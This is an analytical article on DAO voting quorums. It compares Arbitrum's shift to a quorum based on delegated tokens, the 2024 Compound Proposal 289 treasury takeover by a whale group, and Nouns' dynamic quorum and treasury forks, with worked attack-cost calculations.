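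A quorum that is hard to meet also gives sponsors a reason to combine proposals, since they then have to reach it only once. The BoLD vote included an unrelated measure adding a company to the list of approved operators on the second network. A delegate in *AIP* objected that the two should have been separate, and said that if the quorum was the problem, the organisation should discuss how to fix it. Montenegro's formula has the opposite effect, because sponsors gain by splitting a project.

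### A cut that lasted eight months

The first response was ArbitrumDAO's *[Constitutional] AIP* (2025), which lowered the constitutional quorum from 5% to 4.5% of votable tokens and left the non-constitutional quorum at 3%. Its sponsors presented it as a short-term fix.

Changing the quorum is itself a constitutional matter, so the proposal to lower it had to meet the old quorum of 5%. This protects against the weakness in Montenegro's design, where a proposal to weaken the quorum could get a low impact score. But if the quorum had risen beyond what the active delegates could meet, the same rule would have prevented them from lowering it.

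The sponsors expected the cut from 5% to 4.5% to lower the quorum by about 25 million ARB, although half a percent of the 4.3 billion votable tokens is 21.5 million. The number of votable tokens then grew to nearly 4.9 billion. By March 2026 the quorum at 4.5% was 218.9 million ARB, higher than the 214.6 million that the vote on the cut had required at 5%.

### Choosing another denominator

In the longer term, the Foundation planned to measure the quorum against delegated tokens. *Comparing Quorum Requirements across DAOs*, a follow-up report from December 2025, gives most of the figures needed to compare the possible bases for the quorum. The constitutional quorum was 217 million ARB at the time.

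| Denominator | Size | Share that 217M represents |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 10,000M | 2.2% |
| Votable tokens | about 4,800M | 4.5% |
| Delegated tokens | 358M | 61% |
| Turnout in the last five constitutional votes | 213–263M | 83–102% |

Although the requirement looks small as a share of all tokens, it was almost impossible to meet at the usual turnout. The lowest of the five turnouts would have fallen short of it.

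The choice of denominator matters less when nearly everyone in it votes. The follow-up report notes that Tesla requires half of all its shares to take part in a shareholder vote, and that about 2.7 billion of 3.2 billion did so in a recent vote. Optimism, a rival network, already set its quorum at 30% of delegated tokens. However, it counts votes against a proposal towards the quorum, which gives opponents a possible reason to boycott. The Italian bill that would tie the referendum quorum to turnout at the last general election is also meant to leave out people who never vote.

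ArbitrumDAO's *[Constitutional] DVP Quorum & Proposal Cancellation* (2026) sets out the final formula. With D as the number of delegated tokens,

quorum = min(ceiling, max(α·D, floor)).

For constitutional proposals, α is 0.5, the floor is 150 million ARB and the ceiling is 450 million. For non-constitutional proposals, α is 0.4, the floor is 100 million and the ceiling is 300 million.

| Delegated tokens | Constitutional quorum | Other quorum |
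|---|---|---|
| 200M | 150M (floor) | 100M (floor) |
| 280M | 150M (floor) | 112M |
| 349M | 174M | 139M |
| 600M | 300M | 240M |
| 1,000M | 450M (ceiling) | 300M (ceiling) |

The vote ended on 12 March 2026 with 247.9 million votes in favour and 0.4 million against, and the software has since carried out the change. The spending vote of October 2026 therefore came under the 40% rule.

The third row is close to the level of delegation just before the vote. At that level, the reform lowered the constitutional quorum by a fifth and hardly changed the non-constitutional quorum. With the turnout of March 2026, holders of 30% of the active votes would have to stay away to block a constitutional proposal, up from 12%. A group trying to pass one needs 174 million votes instead of 219 million, and must also outvote its opponents.

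The reform also weakened the link between the quorum and the stakes. A constitutional proposal originally needed 67% more tokens than a spending proposal. After the 2025 cut it needed 50% more, and at present levels of delegation it needs only 25% more. When a delegate complained that the gap was shrinking, the Foundation replied that it saw no need to preserve the ratio and wanted constitutional proposals to be easier to pass.

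### If a large holder delegates before the vote

Under the new formula, a token holder can change the quorum. Suppose holders have delegated 350 million tokens, so that the constitutional quorum is 175 million, and a proposal is likely to get 190 million votes in favour. The table shows what happens if somebody with 40 million tokens acts before the vote.

| Change before the vote | Delegated | Quorum | Votes for | Result |
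|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350M | 175M | 190M | Passes |
| An opponent delegates 40M idle tokens | 390M | 195M | 190M | Fails |
| A supporter delegates 40M idle tokens and votes yes | 390M | 195M | 230M | Passes |
| A supporter withdraws 40M | 310M | 155M | 150M | Fails |
| An opponent withdraws 40M | 310M | 155M | 190M | Passes |

The second row shows what the Foundation calls an apathetic delegator attack. Each idle token that an opponent delegates raises the quorum by half a token, so the opponent must delegate a little over 30 million tokens, twice the proposal's margin of 15 million, to block it. The effect is the same whether the opponent then votes no or doesn't vote. Under the old rule, delegating votable tokens did not affect the quorum. Even if an owner who had opted out had made 40 million tokens votable, the quorum would have risen by only 1.8 million.

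The attacker has to delegate the tokens before voting starts, because the software sets the quorum from an earlier snapshot of delegated tokens. But proposals are public for at least three days before that, and usually for weeks on the forum. The attacker also keeps the tokens and can withdraw the delegation afterwards.

The ceiling limits this risk, as Entropy argued, but only when delegation is far above its present level. It applies once holders have delegated 900 million tokens, when the quorum is 450 million, far more than the turnout in any of the recent votes. A proposal with 190 million votes would fail at a much lower level of delegation.

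The floor can also block proposals if delegation collapses. At 65% turnout, constitutional proposals cannot pass once delegated tokens fall below about 231 million. The Foundation accepts this as a deliberate safeguard and says the organisation would then have to get more tokens delegated.

### What a takeover would require

Several delegates feared that a lower quorum would make it cheaper to seize control. In reply, the Foundation described an organisation with 318 million delegated tokens, of which 223 million are active and would oppose an attacker. Under the old rule, the attacker would need just over 223 million tokens to outvote them. Under the new rule, an attacker who bought undelegated tokens and delegated them would also raise the quorum.

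The Foundation stopped its calculation at a quorum of about 273 million, but buying enough tokens to meet that figure raises the quorum again. If the attacker buys X tokens and nobody else votes yes or abstains, meeting the quorum requires

X ≥ 0.5 × (318 + X),

which means at least 318 million. The new rule therefore makes this attack over 40% more expensive in tokens. For a spending proposal, where α is 0.4, the same calculation gives 212 million. That is less than the 223 million needed to outvote the active delegates, so the reform adds no protection to the treasury.

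The result is different if the attacker obtains tokens that others have already delegated, because D then stays the same. In the Foundation's example, the attacker would have had to supply all 209 million tokens of the old constitutional quorum. The new quorum is 159 million, half of the delegated tokens, and slightly more than that is enough to win even if everyone else votes no. This kind of attack therefore needs about 50 million fewer tokens. Such votes are sometimes for sale. LobbyFi, which auctions its voting power, wrote in the BoLD thread that it had voted in favour because bidders for that side had offered more.

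### Objections from the delegates

A delegate called cp0x worried less about outsiders than about the largest delegates. Using the Foundation's figures, cp0x found that 13 of them could meet the new constitutional quorum by themselves, while Entropy put the number under the old rule at 18. cp0x argued that smaller delegates would stop voting once they saw that the quorum no longer depended on them. Entropy replied that the old rule gave the largest delegates even more power, because a few of them could block a proposal. Both are right, since a lower quorum lets fewer large delegates pass a proposal but requires more of them to block it.

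Another delegate wanted an α of 0.5 for ordinary proposals and 0.67 for constitutional ones, so that changes to the rules would need much broader support. The Foundation objected that this would be harder to meet than the existing quorum. With the 320 million delegated tokens that Dune counted in March 2025, the BoLD upgrade would have needed 214 million votes and would have failed despite nearly unanimous support from voters.

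Critics also said that the reform treated a symptom. In *DVP-Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, one described undelegated tokens as a "passive veto" that pressed the organisation to recruit voters, and argued that the new base would remove this pressure. The Foundation answered that the organisation could change the base and recruit voters too, and later reported that recruitment had added about 50 million delegated tokens in December 2025. Others suggested a treasury wallet that would abstain whenever a worthwhile proposal fell short of quorum. The Foundation pointed out that this would in effect lower the quorum by a fixed amount whenever whoever controlled the wallet chose.

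One group that voted against the reform calculated that buying enough tokens to meet the constitutional quorum would cost $18.3 million, down from $56 million when the debate began. Most of that fall must come from the price of ARB, since the reform lowers the quorum by only about a fifth. Supporters replied that buying so many tokens would drive up the price, and that Arbitrum's Security Council, which has 12 elected members, can stop a malicious proposal. In *[Constitutional] DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, cp0x noted that the council needs nine votes to act, so an attacker who got four allies elected could block it.

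Token holders could not easily remove those four. The reform left the threshold for dismissing a council member at 10% of votable tokens, with five sixths of the votes in favour. In March 2026, 10% of votable tokens was about 486 million ARB, nearly 140 million more than all the tokens holders had delegated.

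## Compound's fixed quorum and Nouns' quorum that rises with opposition

Arbitrum's delegates argued about how many tokens a group would have to buy to take control of the organisation. At Compound, a blockchain service for lending and borrowing digital currencies, a group bought enough tokens to win a vote on the treasury in July 2024.

Compound has a fixed approval quorum. According to its documentation, a proposal needs a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour. Each COMP token carries one vote and there are 10 million tokens, so the quorum is 4% of the total. The quorum is the same for a small change to an interest rate as for a large transfer from the treasury.

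### Three requests for treasury tokens

The Golden Boys, a group led by someone using the name Humpy, had designed goldCOMP, an investment product that pays a return on COMP tokens. They wanted Compound's treasury to invest in it. In the first request, *Treasury to Invest 5% of COMP holdings into goldCOMP Vault*, Humpy (2024) asked for 92,000 COMP for one year, with an average yield of 10%. The table gives the totals for all three attempts, taken from *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026).

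| Proposal | Submitted | COMP requested | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 247 | 6 May 2024 | 92,000 | 95,865 | 710,978 | Failed |
| 279 | 15 July 2024 | 92,000 | 118,530 | 578,664 | Failed |
| 289 | 24 July 2024 | 499,000 | 682,191 | 633,636 | Passed |

The third request, for 499,000 COMP, was worth about $24 million. Its text, in Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), still gave the investment as 5% of the treasury's idle COMP, the figure from the first request. If the 92,000 COMP in the first request was 5%, the treasury held about 1.84 million, and 499,000 was 27% of it. Inabinet's *Compound Reels as Whale Voter Dominates DAO* similarly puts the sum at a quarter of the treasury. The 5% figure is correct only as a share of all the COMP in existence.

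Supporters cast 563,591 of their 682,191 votes in the last 34 minutes. Until then the proposal had about 118,600 votes in favour, almost exactly the final total of the second attempt. It was far short of the quorum and losing badly, so opponents who had not yet voted had little reason to do so.

Pahari and colleagues traced the yes votes to 29 linked addresses, which had held only 853 COMP before late March. Most of the new tokens came through four exchanges, and the group borrowed another 118,089 from Compound. Pahari and colleagues' totals show that opposition grew between the second attempt and the third, although they write that it shrank with each attempt. Opposition on the third attempt was still lower than in May, and if opponents had cast as many votes as they did then, they would have won by almost 29,000.

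### Capture or a legitimate win

Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, had warned about the group since May. When the third proposal appeared, he said the group's actions could count as a "governance attack" if they persisted against the will of all the other delegates. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) also quotes the group's defence, in which Humpy objected to the phrase "steal funds" because the contract receiving the tokens allowed only a limited set of actions. In Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*, one observer calls Humpy's methods "pure governance at play".

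The defence is somewhat persuasive. The group published its plan, bought tokens that anyone could have bought, and won a majority under the existing rules. Its members also stood to lose money if they damaged Compound, since they held so much COMP.

The treasury could not recall its tokens without the group's cooperation, and the group could decide who used them to vote. *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, by alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues, estimates that the group's voting power would have risen from 6% to 11% of all COMP. That 11% is about 1.1 million votes, more than twice the average turnout in the first half of 2024. The proposal would therefore have made the group's next one much easier to pass.

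Whether the group was a passing minority depends on what the other holders wanted. Its votes came from 6.8% of all tokens, and holders of almost 87% did not vote. Two weeks later, Compound's voters approved a safeguard against such proposals by 1,398,783 votes to none, without any votes from the group's addresses. That is more than twice the number of votes against Proposal 289, which suggests that most holders who were willing to vote opposed the group. However, voters could support the safeguard without opposing the investment, and some tokens may have changed hands between the two votes.

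### Would a quorum scaled to the sum have stopped it?

If Compound's quorum had risen in a straight line with the share of the treasury requested, from 400,000 yes votes for a proposal that spends nothing to 800,000 for one that requests the whole treasury, a request for 27% would have needed about 508,000 votes, and Proposal 289 would have passed easily.

To stop Proposal 289, the quorum for spending 27% of the treasury had to be above 682,191 votes. A quorum rising in a straight line through that level would reach about 1.44 million votes for the whole treasury, more than both sides together cast on the proposal. It would also have stopped many proposals that nobody opposed. Average turnout in the first half of 2024 was about 508,000 votes, according to *Renewing the Compound Governance Working Group (GWG)* by PGov, Doo_StableLab and AranaDigital. At that turnout, even a unanimous vote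 could not have released more than about 10% of the treasury. Roughly 8% of proposals were already missing the fixed quorum.

A participation quorum would have been easier for the group to meet, because votes against would have counted towards it. Opponents cast 48% of the 1.32 million votes. If the quorum had been 1 million, the group's votes alone would have fallen short, and the votes against would have made up the difference. The opponents could have won by not voting, but with half an hour left they were ahead by more than five to one and had no reason to withhold their votes.

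The group could also have adapted to a higher quorum by buying more tokens or asking for less. Under the steeper formula, a request for 92,000 COMP needs about 452,000 votes, so the group could have sought nearly the same total through five requests of that size. But the late surge would have surprised opponents only once, and the group would have had to beat an alerted opposition each time.

Proposal 289 passed narrowly, with 51.8% of the votes in favour. A 55% majority requirement would have defeated it, as would the rule at Aave, another lending service, that yes votes must exceed no votes by at least 80,000. The group won by 48,555 votes. To reach 55%, it would have needed about 92,000 more tokens, which would have cost some $4.4 million if its purchases did not move the price.

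### The settlement and the new safeguards

Nobody at Compound had the power to veto a proposal that had passed, but its author could still withdraw it. While negotiating with the group behind the proposal, Compound's delegates put forward a rival proposal to transfer control of the software to a shared account run by community members. The two sides reached a deal within two days of the vote. The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024) reports that the group gave up Proposal 289 in return for a plan to pay 30% of Compound's new reserves each year to people who lock up their COMP.

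The payments would have gone to everyone who locked up tokens, in proportion to the amount locked, so the group would have shared them with its opponents. But the payments still needed a vote, and Blockworks' *Token Transparency* (2026) reports that the product had not launched by August 2026.

In August 2024, Compound's voters approved a proposal guardian, a shared account that can cancel malicious proposals before they take effect. In February 2026, Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) extended this power until 2030. Pahari and colleagues examined ten cases in which attackers acquired tokens to win a vote. Five attacks failed, each because a trusted party could cancel the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Such a party helps only if it is alert, and the one at Yuan Finance did nothing. A guardian is also a very small blocking minority,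 because the few people who control it can overrule any majority.

Compound also tried to raise turnout. In September 2024 it began lending the votes of 250,000 treasury tokens to eight active delegates, and average turnout rose by about 205,000 votes to 713,000. That increase is smaller than the number of votes lent, so it does not show that other holders became more attentive. But Proposal 289 would have failed in July if the delegates had had those 250,000 votes and cast them against it.

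Early in 2025, ScopeLift's *Compound Governor Contracts Upgrade* (2025) made the quorum adjustable by vote and added an automatic voting extension for proposals that reach quorum late. The extension suits cases like Proposal 289, which reached 400,000 votes only in the last 34 minutes. A future group could avoid triggering it by casting 400,000 votes early and saving the rest, but opponents would then see a serious threat in time to respond.

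The quorum was still 400,000 votes in September 2025. That month, another proposal to invest treasury tokens met it with 491,250 votes in favour, but lost because 679,050 votes were cast against it (Tally, *Extension of the COMP Yield Strategy*, 2025).

### A quorum that rises with every no vote

Nouns, an organisation that adapted Compound's voting software, lets opponents raise the quorum. It auctions one digital collectible, called a Noun, every day and puts the proceeds into a treasury. Each Noun carries one vote. In 2022 a proposal needed yes votes from 10% of all Nouns, and members feared somebody would pass a proposal to empty the treasury while few people were paying attention.

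Members first discussed a higher fixed quorum. anounymous, in *NIP-1 Dynamic Quroum*, suggested instead that only contested proposals should need more support. The final design, set out by verbs (2022), in *Nouns’ next governance iteration*, has three settings: a minimum quorum m, a maximum M, and a coefficient c that says how much each no vote adds. With Y and Z as the yes and no votes as shares of all Nouns, a proposal passes when

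Y ≥ min(M, m + c·Z) and Y > Z.

In the published baseline, m is 10%, M is 20% and c is 1. The table applies it to an organisation with 1,000 Nouns.

| No votes | Yes votes needed, fixed 10% quorum | Yes votes needed, dynamic quorum | Yes share needed, dynamic quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 50 (5%) | 100 | 150 | 75% |
| 100 (10%) | 101 | 200 | 67% |
| 150 (15%) | 151 | 200 | 57% |
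| 250 (25%) | 251 | 251 | Just over 50% |

Each of the first 100 no votes raises the number of yes votes needed to pass a proposal by one. The next 99 change nothing, because the quorum has reached its maximum and 200 yes votes are still a majority. From the 200th onwards, each no vote again raises the requirement by one, because supporters need a majority.

Opponents gain nothing by boycotting a vote and may help the proposal pass, because voting no never lowers the number of yes votes it needs. Polkadot's first system, which tied the required majority to turnout, also gave opponents almost no reason to boycott.

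Under this rule, the first section's organised group of 120 loses to 100 opponents, and would lose to just 21. The proposal with 250 supporters and 100 opponents passes. A blocking minority has the most power when supporters have only just reached the minimum. For example, a proposal with 105 votes in favour fails if six people vote against it.

With a coefficient of 1, the rule below the maximum requires a lead of 10% of all votes, since Y ≥ 10% + Z means that Y − Z ≥ 10%. Grüner and Tröger found this kind of rule best when voting is voluntary and costly. A coefficient of 2 would give each no vote twice the weight of a yes vote. The maximum lets a proposal pass with a smaller lead once enough people have voted.

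### Opposition instead of impact

The dynamic quorum depends on how many votes are cast against a proposal, not on what the proposal would do. A request for the whole treasury and a request for a small grant both start at 10%, and both need 15% if 5% of the votes are against. This avoids the need for an impact score, which people could manipulate. If people oppose expensive or risky proposals more often, the quorum will still tend to rise with the stakes. But a trivial proposal that irritates many members can face a higher quorum than a dangerous one that few have read.

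The rule therefore assumes that some opponents notice a proposal in time and vote, but it reduces the number needed. If a proposal has 120 supporters, 21 opponents can defeat it, whereas 120 would be needed under a fixed quorum. If nobody notices, 100 votes are enough to pass anything. According to verbs, the rule was meant to stop attacks that exploit voter apathy, not an owner of 51% of the votes.

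Compound's opponents did notice Proposal 289, and cast 633,636 votes against it. If Compound had used Nouns' design, with a minimum quorum of 400,000 votes, a coefficient of 1 and a maximum of 800,000, those votes would have raised the quorum to its maximum, and the proposal would have failed by almost 118,000 votes. About 282,000 votes against would have been enough to stop it, fewer than half of those that opponents cast. The rule would have worked whatever sum a proposal requested, including the 92,000 COMP of the earlier attempts.

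It would also have stopped popular proposals. With those settings, a proposal with 600,000 votes in favour and 250,000 against would miss its quorum of 650,000, despite having the support of 71% of the votes cast. Late voting can help opponents too. At Nouns, a proposal with 150 votes for and 40 against needs 140 and is on course to pass. If 11 more votes against arrive in the last minute, it needs 151, and its supporters have no time to find another vote. When verbs published the design, it listed defences against last-minute swings as a topic for further research.

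### How the rule performed

Turnout at Nouns had recently ranged from 14% to 38%. With a maximum quorum of 20%, a simple majority is enough only when turnout is above 40%, so every contested vote in that range would have needed more than a simple majority. To keep a minority from stalling decisions, verbs suggested setting the maximum at no more than half the highest realistic turnout. At launch, Nouns DAO proposed a maximum of 15%, based on turnout of around 30%.

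Members soon disagreed about the maximum. At the end of March 2023, Nouns DAO's *Proposal 261* (2023) sought to raise it to 20%. It was at 20% by May, when *Dynamic Quorum Updates* (Nounlius, 2023) proposed returning it to 15%, and voters approved. A proposal with 18% in favour and 10% against, for example, passes with a maximum of 15% but fails with one of 20%. One argument for the lower maximum was that a higher barrier gives people less reason to take part. That may be true of supporters, but a higher barrier also makes a no vote more powerful.

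The developers had hoped that successful proposals would command more agreement, but the voting record gives little sign of this. Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan (2026), in *Mapping Partisan Fault Lines Within DAOs*, studied 330 Nouns votes up to September 2023 and found that at least a fifth of voters were on the losing side in about 30% of them. Disagreement persisted until the organisation split. Their figures count accounts rather than Nouns and do not compare votes before and after the new quorum, so they cannot show how many results the quorum changed.

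Lloyd and colleagues also examined the voting records of the accounts that later left. On average, fewer than two of these accounts voted on each of the first 256 proposals, but more than eight voted on each later one. They also increasingly voted alike. In the last 44 votes, 90% of these accounts fell into the same cluster, compared with 47% when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Such a bloc can raise the quorum under the Nouns rule, but only up to the maximum. If its opponents have enough votes to meet that maximum and win a majority, the bloc cannot stop them from spending.

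### Leaving with a share of the treasury

In 2023 Nouns also began to let dissenters form a new organisation with their share of the treasury, if holders of 20% of the Nouns asked for a split. CoinDesk (2023) reported on 9 September that enough holders had signed up to take about a quarter of the $50 million treasury. Others had a week to join. By the deadline the total was 472 Nouns, about 56% of the 845 that Axios' *This NFT project break up is the crypto equivalent of Brexit* (2023) reported that day.

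Some of those who left objected to how Nouns spent its money, and others were traders. Nouns had been selling for less than a Noun's share of the treasury, which was about 36.5 ether, so a trader could buy one, join the split and redeem it at a profit. The Defiant's *Nouns NFT Holders Opt To ‘Rage Quit’ Through New Fork* reports that more than 60% of those who left redeemed their Nouns within days. The size of the exit therefore does not prove that most members had opposed the spending, though some people saw it as a vote of no confidence.

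A right to leave protects dissenters from a minority that can pass proposals, without letting them block anything. Those who stay can spend only their own share of the money. The right protects small groups less, since holders of less than 20% of the tokens cannot start a split by themselves. It also gives traders a reason to break up the organisation whenever a token costs less than its share of the treasury. The original organisation had $22.8 million left after the first split, and Lloyd and colleagues count two more splits since then.
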